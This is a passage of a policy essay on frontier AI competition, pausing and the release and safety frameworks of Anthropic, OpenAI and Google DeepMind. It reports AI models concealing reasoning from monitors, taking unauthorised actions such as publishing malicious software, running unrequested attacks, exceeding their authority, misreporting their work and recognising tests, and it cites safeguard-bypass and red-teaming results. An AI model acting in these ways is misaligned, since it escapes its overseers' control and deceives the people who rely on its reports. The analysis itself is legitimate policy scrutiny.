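Dario Amodei explained his fear in an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He asked listeners to imagine a country suddenly gaining ten million people, each as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in every field. Its economy and science would advance faster, and it would get better at analysing intelligence and controlling drone swarms. A dictatorship that reached this point first might gain an irreversible military advantage. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei had proposed that a coalition of democracies build a lead in AI, deny adversaries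 advanced chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

The argument is strong against an American pause that China ignores, but it does not apply to one that China joins and other countries can verify. Amodei needs his other reasons to reject that kind of pause. The benefits of AI count against any pause. He entered the field hoping to speed up treatments for diseases, including some that had affected his family, and people will die of those diseases during a delay. But a pause postpones the benefits, while a catastrophe could destroy them permanently, so their size alone is not enough to decide whether to pause.

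Some critics reply that the American lead is long enough to allow a slowdown. This seems right for the slowdown Amodei has proposed. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If America is six to twelve months ahead, it could accept that delay and stay ahead even if China didn't slow down. So fear of China is a poor reason to oppose the waiting period, as Amodei himself argues.

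Lifland thinks the lead is much too short. He believes nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress. No lead is that long, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, America would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. Amodei wants to keep building during the talks. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, and about whether China would take a pause as a sign of good faith or as a chance to catch up.

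Export controls could protect the lead during a slowdown. The United States restricts the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and Amodei wants Congress to tighten the rules. In his 2025 essay, he expected AI smarter than almost all people to require millions of chips, which China would struggle to obtain if the controls were well enforced. Unlike racing, controls can lengthen the lead without bringing the dangerous stage closer. In the earlier example, delaying the rival from month 26 to month 30 would give the leader a six-month lead.

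Export controls can also be evaded. Smugglers can move chips, Chinese manufacturers can improve their own, and a company can train on the outputs of a rival's model or steal its weights. China resents the controls, which complicates the talks that Amodei wants to hold at the same time. Washington might be able to use the controls in negotiations if it were willing to relax them in return for limits it could verify.

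Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object to the race because America might lose it, it could lead to war, and whoever was ahead might lose control of the AI. Their account of how it could lead to war also explains why racing makes an agreement harder. Nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, and tests of it are often wrong. Each government is therefore likely to form its own view of who is ahead, and to fear that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. Some strategists think AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. Others doubt it, but the fear alone could make a state quicker to strike in a crisis. A government with that fear will be slow to sign an agreement that might keep it in second place.

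Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush could create the competitor used to justify it. Amodei could answer that a government can change its intentions faster than its opponents can rebuild a lead, and that China has planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI. But a country could lead the world in AI by selling the most useful products and running the most automated factories, without being first to build a system that nobody knows how to control.

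A long lead does not guarantee an agreement. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control, but would have kept its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspection while America stayed armed, and continued its own weapons programme. An American government that offered to slow AI down only after securing its lead would be asking China to accept much the same terms. The two governments did agree in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this requires neither to give up its position.

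## Reasons given for releasing hazardous models

A developer can build a lead without selling anything, and selling its models may shorten that lead because competitors can train on the models' answers.

Safety-focused developers have given four reasons for releasing models they consider hazardous:

- Society needs gradual exposure to AI so that it can adapt.
- Defenders should get a dangerous capability before attackers do.
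- Safeguards make the released product much less dangerous than the model underneath.
- Similar models will soon be available anyway.

Of the four reasons, only gradual exposure and early access for defenders are arguments that a release makes people safer. The other two are arguments that it does little harm, so a company that relies on them still needs some motive to release.

### Gradual exposure

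OpenAI calls its version of gradual exposure "iterative deployment". The company releases a series of increasingly capable models, watches how people use and abuse each one, and applies the lessons to the next. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand the technology, adjust the economy and write rules.

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, in stages during 2019. In February it published a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published two intermediate versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had published their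 own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI associated its earlier caution over GPT-2 with a view it now considered outdated, that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected that the company had released the model in stages, as iterative deployment recommends. He also thought the caution was reasonable given what people knew in 2019. He seems right on both points, and the absence of harm afterwards does not show that the risk was negligible beforehand.

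Iterative deployment worked well in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, though the company's tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Public complaints exposed the problem within days, and OpenAI was able to restore the previous version.

Iterative deployment therefore suits harms that are small at first, easy to notice and reversible, but not an engineered pandemic, where the first failure could kill millions of people. It also works poorly if a model behaves well only because it is too weak to get away with misbehaving, since developers could then learn little from its record about how a stronger successor would behave.

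Society also needs time to adapt between releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 seven weeks after that. Each step may be small, but a legislature that takes years to pass a law cannot respond to one model before the next is released.

The public may also be adapting to the wrong models, since people can't get used to systems they never see. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the sources described internal models that had concealed their reasoning or produced misleading explanations for human monitors. A company can describe or demonstrate a model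 without selling it. By Amodei's account, Claude Mythos Preview changed officials' minds about cybersecurity months before ordinary customers could use a model of its class.

### Defenders before attackers

The argument for giving defenders early access depends on the assumptions that a company can tell defenders from attackers, that attackers will not soon get an equivalent model, and that defenders can turn their head start into lasting protection. The last assumption often holds for software flaws, because someone who finds a flaw can correct the code and send the correction, or patch, to every user.

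A head start helps more when defenders can fix flaws quickly. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, a four-month head start leaves a quarter unfixed. For hospital equipment or factory controllers, where fixing half might take a year, the same head start leaves 79 per cent unfixed. Patches can also help attackers, who compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then target people who haven't installed the update.

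Giving defenders early access works much less well against biological weapons. A scientist who learns how to make a virus more dangerous can't quickly protect people from it. Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from a published genome to the first authorisations in Western countries, which was exceptionally fast, and much longer to reach most of the world. Other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or improving ventilation, also take years to spread. If defences halve the vulnerability every two years, 89 per cent of it remains after a four-month head start. Vaccine researchers could still benefit from early access to some abilities, but that is a reason to give them access, not to release those abilities to everyone four months later.

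This limits what can be learned from Anthropic's experience with Mythos. In June, Amodei expected biological risks to follow the cyber risks soon, and thought serious risks from AI autonomy might come not long after. Neither kind of risk has an equivalent of the software patch. He believes AI systems will be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or maliciously used AI, but defenders can have those tools without a general release.

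### Safeguards

Developers argue that the relevant risk is what remains after they apply several layers of safeguards. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. They may also check customers' identities, monitor accounts and ban people who seem to be planning harm.

Amodei's second pacing essay relies heavily on the argument that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Anthropic had acted on this belief in May 2025. Obsolete reports that evaluators had found Claude Opus 4 might help novices make bioweapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu".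 Anthropic released Opus 4 anyway, under stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model.

There is good evidence that such protections work fairly well. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested 10,000 artificial attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. But when the company invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four people got through all eight challenges within a week. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a general way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this had become harder. For biological misuse, experts needed about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

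A company can tolerate some safeguard failures when the risk is spam or petty fraud, but even one may be too many when the risk is a weapon that could kill millions. If each attempt to get past a model's safeguards has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company notices and bans the person after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Identity checks matter because someone who could make ten attempts on each of ten accounts would again have a 63 per cent chance.

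Strict safeguards have a commercial cost. According to Constantin, Amodei said that biologists joke about how much Anthropic's models block, and that rivals use this to win customers. He also said that Anthropic had detected and stopped possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Outsiders can't easily judge how serious those attempts were.

All these protections work only while the model stays on the company's servers and the danger comes from a user. Someone who steals the weights can remove the protections. A company that keeps the weights to itself can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June on the Trump administration's orders. OpenAI couldn't have recalled GPT-2 after publishing it for anyone to download.

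### Similar models soon

One more release seems to add little risk if other companies are about to offer the same capability. Developers make a related argument about stopping development. In its 2026 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic warns that the world could become "less safe" if one careful developer paused while others went ahead. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks also let them relax safeguards in response to rivals.

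The argument that someone else will release a similar model anyway is strong when an equally capable model is already free to download, because withholding another protects almost nobody. It is weaker when the other model is only expected soon. Suppose an unrestricted model will appear in month 12. Company A releases a similar one in month 9, reasoning that this adds only three months of danger. Company B, expecting A's release, uses the same reasoning to release its own in month 6, and company C, expecting B's, releases in month 3. Together, the three companies have added nine months of danger.

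The argument that rivals will soon release similar models also conflicts with the reason for giving defenders early access. If defenders can repair a great deal of software in four months, then a company does a great deal of harm by releasing a dangerous model four months before its rivals. A company that restricts a launch to give defenders those months is inconsistent if it later dismisses the same lead as negligible to justify a wider release.

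It can say without contradicting itself that the restricted period has served its purpose, or that its safeguards have improved. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had models of that class and six months after it announced Mythos Preview. The forecast that others would catch up was right, but six months was long enough for a restricted launch to matter.

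### Three releases in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI combined these reasons differently in three releases.

| Release | Main hazard | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Selected organisations working on cyber defence |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Cyberattacks, and help for skilled makers of biological weapons | The public for Fable 5; vetted organisations for the less restricted Mythos 5 |
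| GPT-6 Astra, September | Cyberattacks at OpenAI's "Critical" level | Paying customers, with advanced cyber abilities blocked; a small group of testers for those abilities |

Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to about a dozen large companies and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before such models became common. Britain's AI Security Institute supported the claim that the danger was real. In its tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a long simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

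Members of a Discord group got into the model on the first day of the restricted launch, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. Developers also fixed flaws much more slowly than the model found them, and more than 99 per cent of those it had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even so, this release fits its stated reason best, because defenders could reduce the hazard while most potential attackers had to wait.

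In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, citing its stronger cyber safeguards. It limited Mythos 5, from the same model family, to vetted organisations whose legitimate work the public restrictions would block. With two versions, Anthropic does not have to apply the same safeguards to security teams and anonymous customers. In its system card, the safety report published with the models, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with biological or chemical weapons, but judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel ones.

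Later events showed that Mythos 5 could also act in harmful ways that no customer had asked for, which Anthropic's vetting of customers could not have prevented. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the model took unauthorised actions in one of two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in late July. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package published by the model had run on 15 systems. Freedom Bunker reports that in separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, models took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These figures don't show how Mythos 5 compares with other models, because they don't include the number of runs for each model.

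OpenAI also justified releasing GPT-6 Astra mainly by pointing to safeguards. Under its framework as revised in 2025, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI assigned Astra to that level on 1 September and began the release two days later. It had said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level and had tightened its internal controls, so the decision was less hasty than the two-day gap suggests. The public version declined advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders less restricted access.

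On 28 September, the AI Security Institute reported its tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reports that Astra completed an unrequested, simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The result shows how much depends on the classifiers, and that making a model more capable can also make it more likely to exceed its instructions. It doesn't show how often the public product would do this, because the classifiers might stop it.

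In both the June and September releases, the developers had planned most visibly for customers who might misuse the models, but models also acted on their own in external tests and later incidents. Safeguards against misuse can help with both problems if they block a dangerous action whether a customer or the model started it, while checking customers' identities helps only with misuse.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

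OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model strayed beyond its authority and did not adequately tell users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Releasing it for any of the four reasons would not have solved either problem. Early access for defenders, for example, does not help if the model may go beyond what they authorise.

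Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, placed the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biological and chemical weapons. It was the first model at the High level for AI self-improvement that OpenAI had released outside the company. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

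The same document makes it hard to tell how fully OpenAI had fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of OpenAI's complaints about GPT-6.1. It was also better than GPT-6 at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI found that the new models had become less resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards, and adjusted which requests they would refuse.

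Zvi praised OpenAI for reporting these results plainly but thought its precautions would not be enough when they mattered most. He also argued that if newer models only match earlier ones on alignment tests, developers are losing ground, because the newer models face harder tasks and are better at recognising tests. The scores alone can't establish this, but they don't support the view that safeguards naturally improve as fast as capabilities.

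### Anthropic's hold on new releases

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a hold on general releases that, unlike the pretraining delay, has no stated length. Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The argument that safeguards make a hazardous model acceptable also implies that a company should hold the model back when its safeguards are too weak. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the full internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. IBTimes UK quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

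Six days before the announcement, Mills had reported employees' fears about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. If those models deceive the people monitoring them, better misuse classifiers would be the wrong condition for release, because classifiers mainly detect dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic has not said whether the models it is holding back are the ones its employees described. It could clear this up by publishing a separate condition for releasing models that might mislead their overseers.

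### Safe Superintelligence's plan

Safe Superintelligence planned to avoid decisions about releasing hazardous models by releasing nothing before superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever told Bloomberg in June 2024 that he wanted to protect the company from the demands of selling a complicated product and from a "competitive rat race". Under this plan, outsiders could not misuse the company's early models, and no customers would be waiting for the next one.

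But nobody outside the company would find the faults either. Its first release would also be its most dangerous, and the public would have had no experience with anything it had built. Because the plan leaves out gradual exposure, the company would have to be right about safety the first time.

Sutskever came to share some of this concern. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now thought it more important for AI to be "deployed incrementally and in advance". He argued that developers have to show people very powerful AI because it is hard to imagine. He compared AI with aeroplanes and the Linux operating system, which became safer as people used them and fixed the failures they found. He said that even a company aiming straight for superintelligence would release it gradually.

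His comparison has the same limit as iterative deployment. Aviation can learn from a crash because the rest of the world survives it. His practical reason for changing the plan was that superintelligence might take a long time to build. A company without a product for many years may run out of money before it reaches its goal. As of mid-November 2026, Safe Superintelligence had still released nothing, so his doubts had not visibly changed what the company did.

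### How much commercial need explains

Companies release models by default because of commercial need. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's share prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases as essential to staying at the frontier. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "a new standard for professional work", with better results at lower cost. Customers benefit from such products, but defending computer networks and preparing society for superintelligence do not require cheaper spreadsheet assistants.

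Commercial interest also explains the form of the restrictions. Blocking a few dangerous abilities lets a company sell everything else, and offering a second version to vetted organisations recovers some of the lost sales. Tech Trenches criticises Anthropic's November announcement on similar grounds, noting that the products that bring in immediate revenue arrived on schedule.

But commercial need alone does not readily explain why Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from most customers for four months, since many of them would presumably have paid for access. A purely commercial company might have done the same to avoid lawsuits or a public scandal. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone, since Mythos Preview cost five times as much to use as its previous best model. Still, giving cyber defenders access first follows from Anthropic's stated reason, and a company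 that only wanted to ration computing power could have sold access to the highest bidders.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 is weaker evidence that safety outweighed profit. An agent that goes beyond its authority and describes its work badly is dangerous, but business customers would also complain about it, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to withhold it.

Anthropic's November hold has so far cost it fairly little. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, counts the paused launches among the safety practices Anthropic adopted voluntarily, and Scripps News reports that Amodei described the delays as costly. However, the company's best public models were only three weeks old when he announced the hold, so customers had little reason to leave yet. Pressure to end the hold will grow if OpenAI or Google releases something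 clearly better. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares had already dipped below their initial price the week before the essay. If a rival pulls ahead while the classifiers are still inadequate, and Anthropic keeps holding its models back, commercial need will explain its behaviour much less well than it does now.

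## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

In that situation, it would be mostly up to Anthropic whether to keep holding its models back. Since February 2026, the company's safety framework has made its promises of delay depend on what rivals are doing. Such a promise, called a competitor-contingent commitment, binds a developer only if its rivals are behind it or take similar precautions. OpenAI made a different promise about competitors in 2018, under which it would drop out of the race.

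### The OpenAI Charter

In its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned about late-stage work on artificial general intelligence "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building such a system first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

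This promise addresses a weakness in the argument for joining the race, which is that every new company adds a competitor. Keeping the promise would remove one when haste is most dangerous. In the simplest version of the Armstrong model, going from three teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 50 per cent.

The conditions are loose, however, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is close to success. The clause is also hard to trigger in a close race, because a company a month or two behind can reasonably think it may still finish first. If the two leading companies both had such a clause, each could conclude that the other should step aside.

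OpenAI has never publicly applied the clause. It came closest in November 2023, after its board dismissed Altman. Reuters reported that the directors approached Amodei about running OpenAI and merging it with Anthropic, and that he declined. But the board was trying to resolve a crisis it had caused, and it did not publicly cite the Charter. OpenAI did not change the clause's wording when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A year later, Anthropic was a plausible candidate for OpenAI's help, but OpenAI could say that its own best model was about as good.

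### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic based the structure of its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released in September 2023, on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) required a set of safeguards. Anthropic classed its models at the time as ASL-2 and set stricter safeguards for ASL-3 models, which could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It promised to pause training or delay release if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. This promise was based on absolute risk, so it generally applied regardless of what rivals did.

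*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an exception that was in Anthropic's policy from the start. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor who was about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless development. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it no longer required an imminent catastrophe. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the American government to regulate.

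The policy has changed often.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Sets safety levels and promises a pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; requires full testing every six months instead of three; widens the exception for rivals |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds one for help to state weapons programmes; drops the promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
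| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds Risk Reports, a safety roadmap and competitor-contingent commitments |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may still pause in other cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
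| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; allows Anthropic to limit full Risk Reports to 200 employees; requires it to disclose redactions |

Some of these changes tightened the policy, but several relaxed a requirement shortly before it would have become burdensome. Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic left out sophisticated insiders because it thought the main danger from such a model was that many users would get around its safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal it hardly affected the risk.

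Anthropic also reported its own lapses in a review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The second lapse matters more because it can make a model look safer than it is, though Anthropic judged the risk to be low.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the 3.0 rewrite, opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed this language in the rewrite.

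### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that this was becoming harder to establish and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

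Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept only the higher of its two thresholds for AI research and no longer promised an affirmative case, though the new Risk Reports may cover some of the same material.

Anthropic justified the rewrite by citing what it called a collective action problem, in which companies could together get a good result that none can get alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one pauses to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concluded that a pause could make the world less safe, so it dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

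Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before keeping it had done any harm. Anthropic also treats its rivals' speed as fixed. In Gan's model, rivals partly slow down when one company does. If real companies behave like that, pausing alone would achieve more than Anthropic assumes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises the two lists.

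| When AI can | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to create novel weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and share warnings with policymakers | Show the same for well-funded groups, probably with security that can resist state hackers |
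| Commit sabotage while working with sensitive systems | Report on the models' behaviour, the monitoring and the level of risk | Show that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse AI development, test alignment and get outside review | Show that states, malicious employees and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

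Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry standard for known weapons and sabotage. It makes no such forecast for novel weapons or automated research, where the danger is greatest. The list omits cyberattacks, which Anthropic had earlier kept under "active assessment". Williams and Freund suggest that the company may no longer have thought they could cause a catastrophe. But six weeks after the rewrite, it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber abilities.

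Two kinds of document replaced the promise to pause. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and the company reports on whether it meets them. One goal was to build an internal system that found ways around Anthropic's weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it offers rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. Such goals can lead to useful work, but a company could meet all of them and still release a model that is too dangerous.

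Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months on its released models and its riskiest internal ones. In them, it has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it.

### When Anthropic has promised to wait

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which rivals' behaviour creates a duty for Anthropic. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

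| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does |
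| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead puts premise 4 in writing, since the company would use its lead to work on safety until the lead ran out. Its promise to match its rivals when they are all careful resembles the best strategy in an assurance game. But if every developer adopted the same clause, they could all be careless without breaking their word, so one of them would still have to be careful before the others were.

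In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave roughly this situation as its reason for the rewrite. It could easily arise, because one careless company is enough. If each of four rivals had an independent 80 per cent chance of showing that it had contained the risk, the chance that at least one could not show this would be 59 per cent.

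The standard of evidence also favours going ahead. Anthropic's promise to wait applies only if it has clear evidence that nobody is close behind, and it will seldom have that evidence because it cannot see its rivals' unreleased models. The opposite default would require it to wait unless it had clear evidence that a rival was close.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. Version 3.1 made this explicit, and the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Amodei made a stronger promise in an essay, to stop if Anthropic ever concluded that safe AI was impossible. That promise does not depend on rivals, but version 3.4 contains nothing like it.

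The policy also has a procedure for cases where Anthropic thinks that AI is imposing a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies training or releasing a model partly because its own marginal risk is low. Its Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision and set out the benefits of continuing. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

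Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve these reports. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with no financial stake in the company, must approve the report too.

### Crossing the threshold in November

In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had reached the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if AI can replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI's abilities improve twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, provided that automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

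Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and training efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold gain, and a year at double the rate gives an 81-fold gain.

In July Anthropic added that steady progress would not meet the test, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. It wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and it thought a steady trend might just continue. The drawback is that a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without meeting the test.

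In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach the threshold for AI self-improvement and had sometimes been slow to recognise past accelerations. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was also considering an update to the RSP that would preserve human control over the development of its models. On 10 November, Anthropic filed an amendment saying it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

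The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two statements are consistent, since Anthropic was assessing an existing model on 9 November and predicting its own progress on 10 November.

Reaching the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause. The company had to carry out its own plan for automated research. For any highly capable model, it also had to get an outside review if it removed important information from the public Risk Report. On the public evidence, neither of its promises to delay applied. Amodei thought the leading American companies were a few months apart at most, so Anthropic could hardly be sure that no rival was close. Also, not every competitor had shown that it could contain the risk.

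The postponed pretraining and the 14-day waiting period were therefore voluntary. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei said the company had raised the standards it must meet before it trains the next generation. This is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a binding promise. But outsiders have little to hold it to, because it set the new standards itself and can change them.

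### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework that September. Both documents let each company respond to competitors' weak safeguards.

| | When the clause applies | What the company may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The industry is imposing a high risk, and Anthropic's own share is relatively small | Go ahead despite the high absolute risk | A published explanation, and approval by the board and LTBT if the comparison plays a major role |
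| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards for that kind of danger | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt some of the protections it recommends | None specific to this case |

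OpenAI's clause has the clearest limit, because the company must stay safer than the rival it is responding to. But it lets OpenAI reduce safeguards it already has, whereas Anthropic says it will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever others do. OpenAI also does not require a separate body such as the LTBT to approve any such reduction. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so this clause may change.

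Google DeepMind's clause is the vaguest. The company says that some protections do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, so it presents them as recommendations for the industry. It had taken this position by February 2025, a year before Anthropic did much the same. Anthropic's rewrite therefore brought it closer to its competitors, although under the race-to-the-top argument the competitors should have moved closer to Anthropic.

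### Karnofsky's defence

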